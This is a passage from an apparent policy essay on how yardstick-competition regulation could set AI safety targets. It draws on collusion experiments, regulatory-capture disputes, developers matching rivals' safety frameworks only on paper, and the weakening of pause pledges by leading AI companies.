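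One of the 13 mergers Agrell and Teusch studied fitted the pattern. Three networks, two of them on the efficiency frontier, merged in 2016. They were scattered across the country, whereas merging networks are usually neighbours. Their measured efficiency rose by about 3 percentage points as soon as the comparison changed, but there was no lasting improvement. Agrell and Teusch recommend screening such mergers rather than replacing the whole system. A merger would matter more among a dozen AI developers, since it could remove the only company that follows a practice.

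### Agreeing to stay mediocre

Companies can also agree to keep targets low. Under Shleifer's rule, if every company lets its costs rise, every company's price rises too. But each company could then make a large profit by cutting its own costs, and this temptation makes the agreement fragile. The temptation disappears if the regulator sets everyone's price at the lowest cost.

*Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) compared four yardsticks in a laboratory experiment with 132 students. Each pair of students ran two imaginary companies, one twice the size of the other, for at least 20 rounds. In each round, the students could chat anonymously before each chose a unit cost from 1 to 20, and the yardstick then set the prices. Students earned money from profits and from a "managerial benefit", which represented the easier life of a manager who does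 not have to cut costs and was greatest at a unit cost of 12.

If both students chose a cost of 12, each earned 6 per unit sold, all of it managerial benefit. Under Shleifer's rule, a student who then cut costs to 1 could still charge 12 and earn about 12 per unit, at least until the other retaliated. When the lowest cost set the price, the same cut lowered the price to 1, and the student earned about 1 per unit.

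| What set a company's price | Rounds in which both chose 12 | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of both, weighted by size | 43% | 10.76 |
| Simple average cost of both | 71% | 10.99 |
| The other company's cost (Shleifer's rule) | 56% | 9.80 |
| The lowest cost | 92% | 11.65 |

The yardstick based on the best performer led to the highest prices. The 92% figure overstates deliberate collusion, because under that rule choosing 12 makes sense without any agreement, as long as the other company does the same. Customers pay the high price whether or not the companies collude. Shleifer's rule did best, but its average price was still far above the price of 1 that the theory predicts for students who don't cooperate.

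The ranking of the other yardsticks is less settled. Dijkstra and colleagues report that an earlier experiment, *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2003), found higher prices under Shleifer's rule than under an average that included the company's own costs. That experiment used two companies of equal size. The number of companies probably matters too. Under Shleifer's rule in the newer experiment, pairs colluded fully in 64% of rounds and groups of three in 44%. A dozen developers would find it harder still to collude, and unlike the students in the experiment, they could face prosecution.

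In the model in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002), companies have to agree to collude before they learn how productive they are, and can't communicate afterwards. Under these conditions, collusion harms society only if the companies can commit to paying each other. A productive company that holds back gives up a reward, so it would presumably want compensation. AI developers could disguise such a payment more easily than most companies, since some already invest in each other or sell each other computing power.

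Tangerås also finds that when companies can collude, the benefit of comparing them disappears as their private information becomes almost perfectly correlated. Without collusion, such similar companies would be the most useful to compare. A regulator that relies on comparing two very similar developers should therefore watch how closely they cooperate.

AI developers might not need a secret agreement to keep the standard low. The EU Code of Practice defines best practice as what providers accept, so a method that they all decline never becomes best practice. However, unlike local monopolies, each developer has a reason to accept a method that the others decline, because a better safety record may win customers from them.

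### Supporting rules that hurt rivals more

A rule that raises a company's costs can still benefit the company if it raises rivals' costs more. A developer that already runs an expensive evaluation programme pays nothing extra when the programme becomes compulsory, but a smaller rival may have to raise its prices or leave the market.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were harming start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

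The exemption is a good answer about start-ups, but not about Anthropic's large competitors. But SB 53 would do little to hurt them, because it mainly requires them to publish and report things. Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and some of the measures it recommends for the whole industry go beyond what it promises to do itself. A law requiring those measures would raise Anthropic's own costs too. GovAI makes nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's, arguing that if Anthropic really believes companies can't solve the problem by acting alone, it should be pushing harder for strong regulation.

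Companies at the bottom of a ranking also have interests. Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, objected that the index penalises open-weight models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone". This warning is a reasonable objection to letting a leading developer write the rules, but not to using that developer's verified results as evidence.

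A regulator can judge a proposed rule without working out a company's motives. It can check whether the rule requires the leader's own method when others would work as well, and whether it covers companies whose models can't cause the harm. It should be most suspicious of a rule that would require no change from the leader and do little to reduce risk.

### Matching on paper

Copying a rival's policy usually takes much less work than carrying it out. If an index or a law gives credit for having a written policy, a company can close much of its measured gap with the leader without changing how it builds or releases models.

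xAI's framework sets capability thresholds, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% as an advisory committee, the highest score for that criterion, but noted that OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it. A rival that copied this committee would get a high score on the same criterion without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

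Still, a written promise can change what a company does. Anthropic says it developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons because its framework made stronger safeguards a condition of launching more capable models. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. The promise worked because it named the conditions under which the company had to act. When a regulator finds similar wording in two frameworks, it should compare what each company must do when a test goes badly.

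### When the leader retreats

Anthropic began setting a weaker example in one important respect in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its framework replaced several promises to act alone with recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy implied that the company would pause training or release if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

| Issue | Older versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot keep risk acceptable | It implied that it would pause | It publishes its assessment and reasoning, but need not pause |
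| Theft of weights by hostile governments | It promised strong protection at higher capability levels | It recommends this protection for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | It had to have them | It has to keep them at least as strong |
| Weaker safeguards at competitors | It could lower its own | It starts from a lower level and adds more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |

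Anthropic's main reason was that it feared careful companies would fall behind if they paused alone. It also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported still gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

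Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were too ambiguous to make a strong case. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards planned for later models may be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND describes its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible".

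Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, whereas a report that admits high risk and justifies release anyway will attract less attention. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. They prefer an openly weaker promise to one that the company would not keep.

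Later changes partly answered the critics. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic may still pause if a model looks too dangerous, but rivals and regulators can no longer count on it to do so.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust some requirements in response to competitors, and the institute's reviewers considered Google DeepMind's earlier pause commitments effectively void. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This may affect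 their judgement of how much the changes matter, but anyone can check the changes by comparing the published versions.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, which found that some changes made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear explanation. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards. By August its framework said only that the company "may" give qualified outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's record is more mixed. The Future of Life Institute credits its updated framework with covering manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but criticises it for dropping the pause commitment.

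Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a weaker document can have stronger internal practices. A company may also change a promise because it has learned that the original was badly designed. Anthropic at least published its reasons. When a company gives none, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or just wants less demanding commitments.

If every developer is expected to match the current best, the leading company can lower the standard for all of them by weakening its own practices. Suppose the three best of 12 developers score 90, 70 and 60, and the first drops to 70. A target set at the best score falls by 20 points, while one set at the average of all 12 falls by less than 2 and one set at the third-best score does not change.

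### Do rivals copy a leader voluntarily?

Anthropic hoped that its safety framework would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer and rivals voluntarily adopt the leader's practices. The best evidence for such a race is the spread of these frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done so since.

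Anthropic's example probably helped, since many companies modelled their frameworks on its own. But most of the others published theirs after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised governments they would, so the later adopters may have been responding to governments as much as to Anthropic. California, New York and the EU then addressed frameworks in law. Even so, the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that four of the nine companies it assessed had not published one: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai.

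Anthropic also says that some companies have introduced filters against biological weapons similar to its own. Adopting a filter is more impressive than copying a document, because a filter affects what users can do. But it is also one of the easier safeguards to copy, now that Anthropic has published a low-cost design.

Some of the leaders' other practices had spread much less by the time of SaferAI's study:

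| Practice in the framework | Best score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight of the other 11 scored 0% |
| An oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Ten scored 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0% |
| A board committee for risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine scored 10% or less |

Anthropic was also alone in promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. The leaders did not copy each other much either. Anthropic scored only 10% for an advisory committee, where OpenAI scored highest, and 25% for a board committee.

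The practices that spread were those a company could publish or build without giving up much control. An oversight body or an auditor can obstruct management. Embedded evaluators fall in between. OpenAI adopted them within weeks of Anthropic, but gave them narrower access. A regulator can therefore expect some imitation without a rule, especially of methods that are easy to adopt, but should not count on it for practices that let someone else overrule the company.

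Companies that copy a leader's stronger commitments may also copy its retreats. GovAI fears that rivals will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the reports and published goals that Anthropic introduced with it. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought that Anthropic's retreat had already undermined frameworks "across the board". But the weakening cannot all be blamed on version 3.0, because some of it came earlier. Anthropic had widened its own escape clause in October 2024, OpenAI added a clause about competitors in April 2025, and xAI weakened its framework that August. Companies under the same competitive pressure may have reached the same conclusion independently.

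### Designing targets that survive these responses

A regulator can stop a target from falling by writing the leader's verified result into the rule, instead of requiring companies to follow "the best current practice". That result becomes a floor for every developer, including the leader if it later does worse. Anthropic has voluntarily set itself a similar floor by promising to keep its existing safeguards at least as strong. But a permanent floor makes the ratchet effect worse, because a developer that reveals a good result can never go back to a weaker one. The floor should apply to the result rather than the method, because otherwise it can preserve a method that no longer works. A regulator should lower the floor only on evidence that it was wrong or is no longer useful, not just because the leader is doing less.

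Fixing targets for a set period lets the leader benefit from an improvement before its own target rises. But if every target changes on the same date, a developer that improves just before that date has a reason to hide the improvement until afterwards. The regulator could instead protect each improvement for the same length of time, starting on the day the developer reports it. For severe dangers, even a year may be too long to wait before expecting more of the other developers. The regulator could then raise their targets immediately and keep only the leader's fixed for the full period.

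A leader may also need a reward. Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, describes a bonus for a company that outperforms the others. If the bonus is large enough, every company that can do well tries to, and they compete the bonus away, so the scheme costs society nothing. An AI regulator without money for bonuses could offer the leader faster reviews or preference in government contracts. It should not offer weaker testing, since the leader in one practice may be careless in another.

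Rewarding one result can also lead companies to neglect others. When Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed amount per patient, critics feared that hospitals would send people home too early. Stays shortened by about a quarter between 1980 and 1985, but Tangerås cites research that found no sign that discharged patients were sicker than before. The risk is harder to check for AI, because many safety failures are rarer than hospital readmissions.

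Protected disclosure would let a developer show a regulator its real results and methods without giving them to rivals. The regulator could also promise that, for a time, it won't use a voluntary report to tighten that developer's own target, but it should not promise to overlook a danger the report reveals. Germany's electricity regulator withholds data that Norway's publishes. Secrecy makes the comparison harder to manipulate, but Agrell and Teusch point out that it also stops other companies from learning from the best, makes regulatory capture easier and weakens public trust. A regulator could keep commercially sensitive figures secret while publishing the target, the calculation behind it, and enough of the leading developer's method for others to follow.

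Developers that want to share safety methods directly may worry about competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. A competition authority could give advance clearance for exchanges about tests, attacks and repairs. However, developers could also use these meetings to agree to do less, as the students did in their chats. The clearance should exclude prices, launch dates and any agreement to limit what a company does for safety. An official could attend the meetings, and each developer should remain free to adopt a better safeguard without asking the others.
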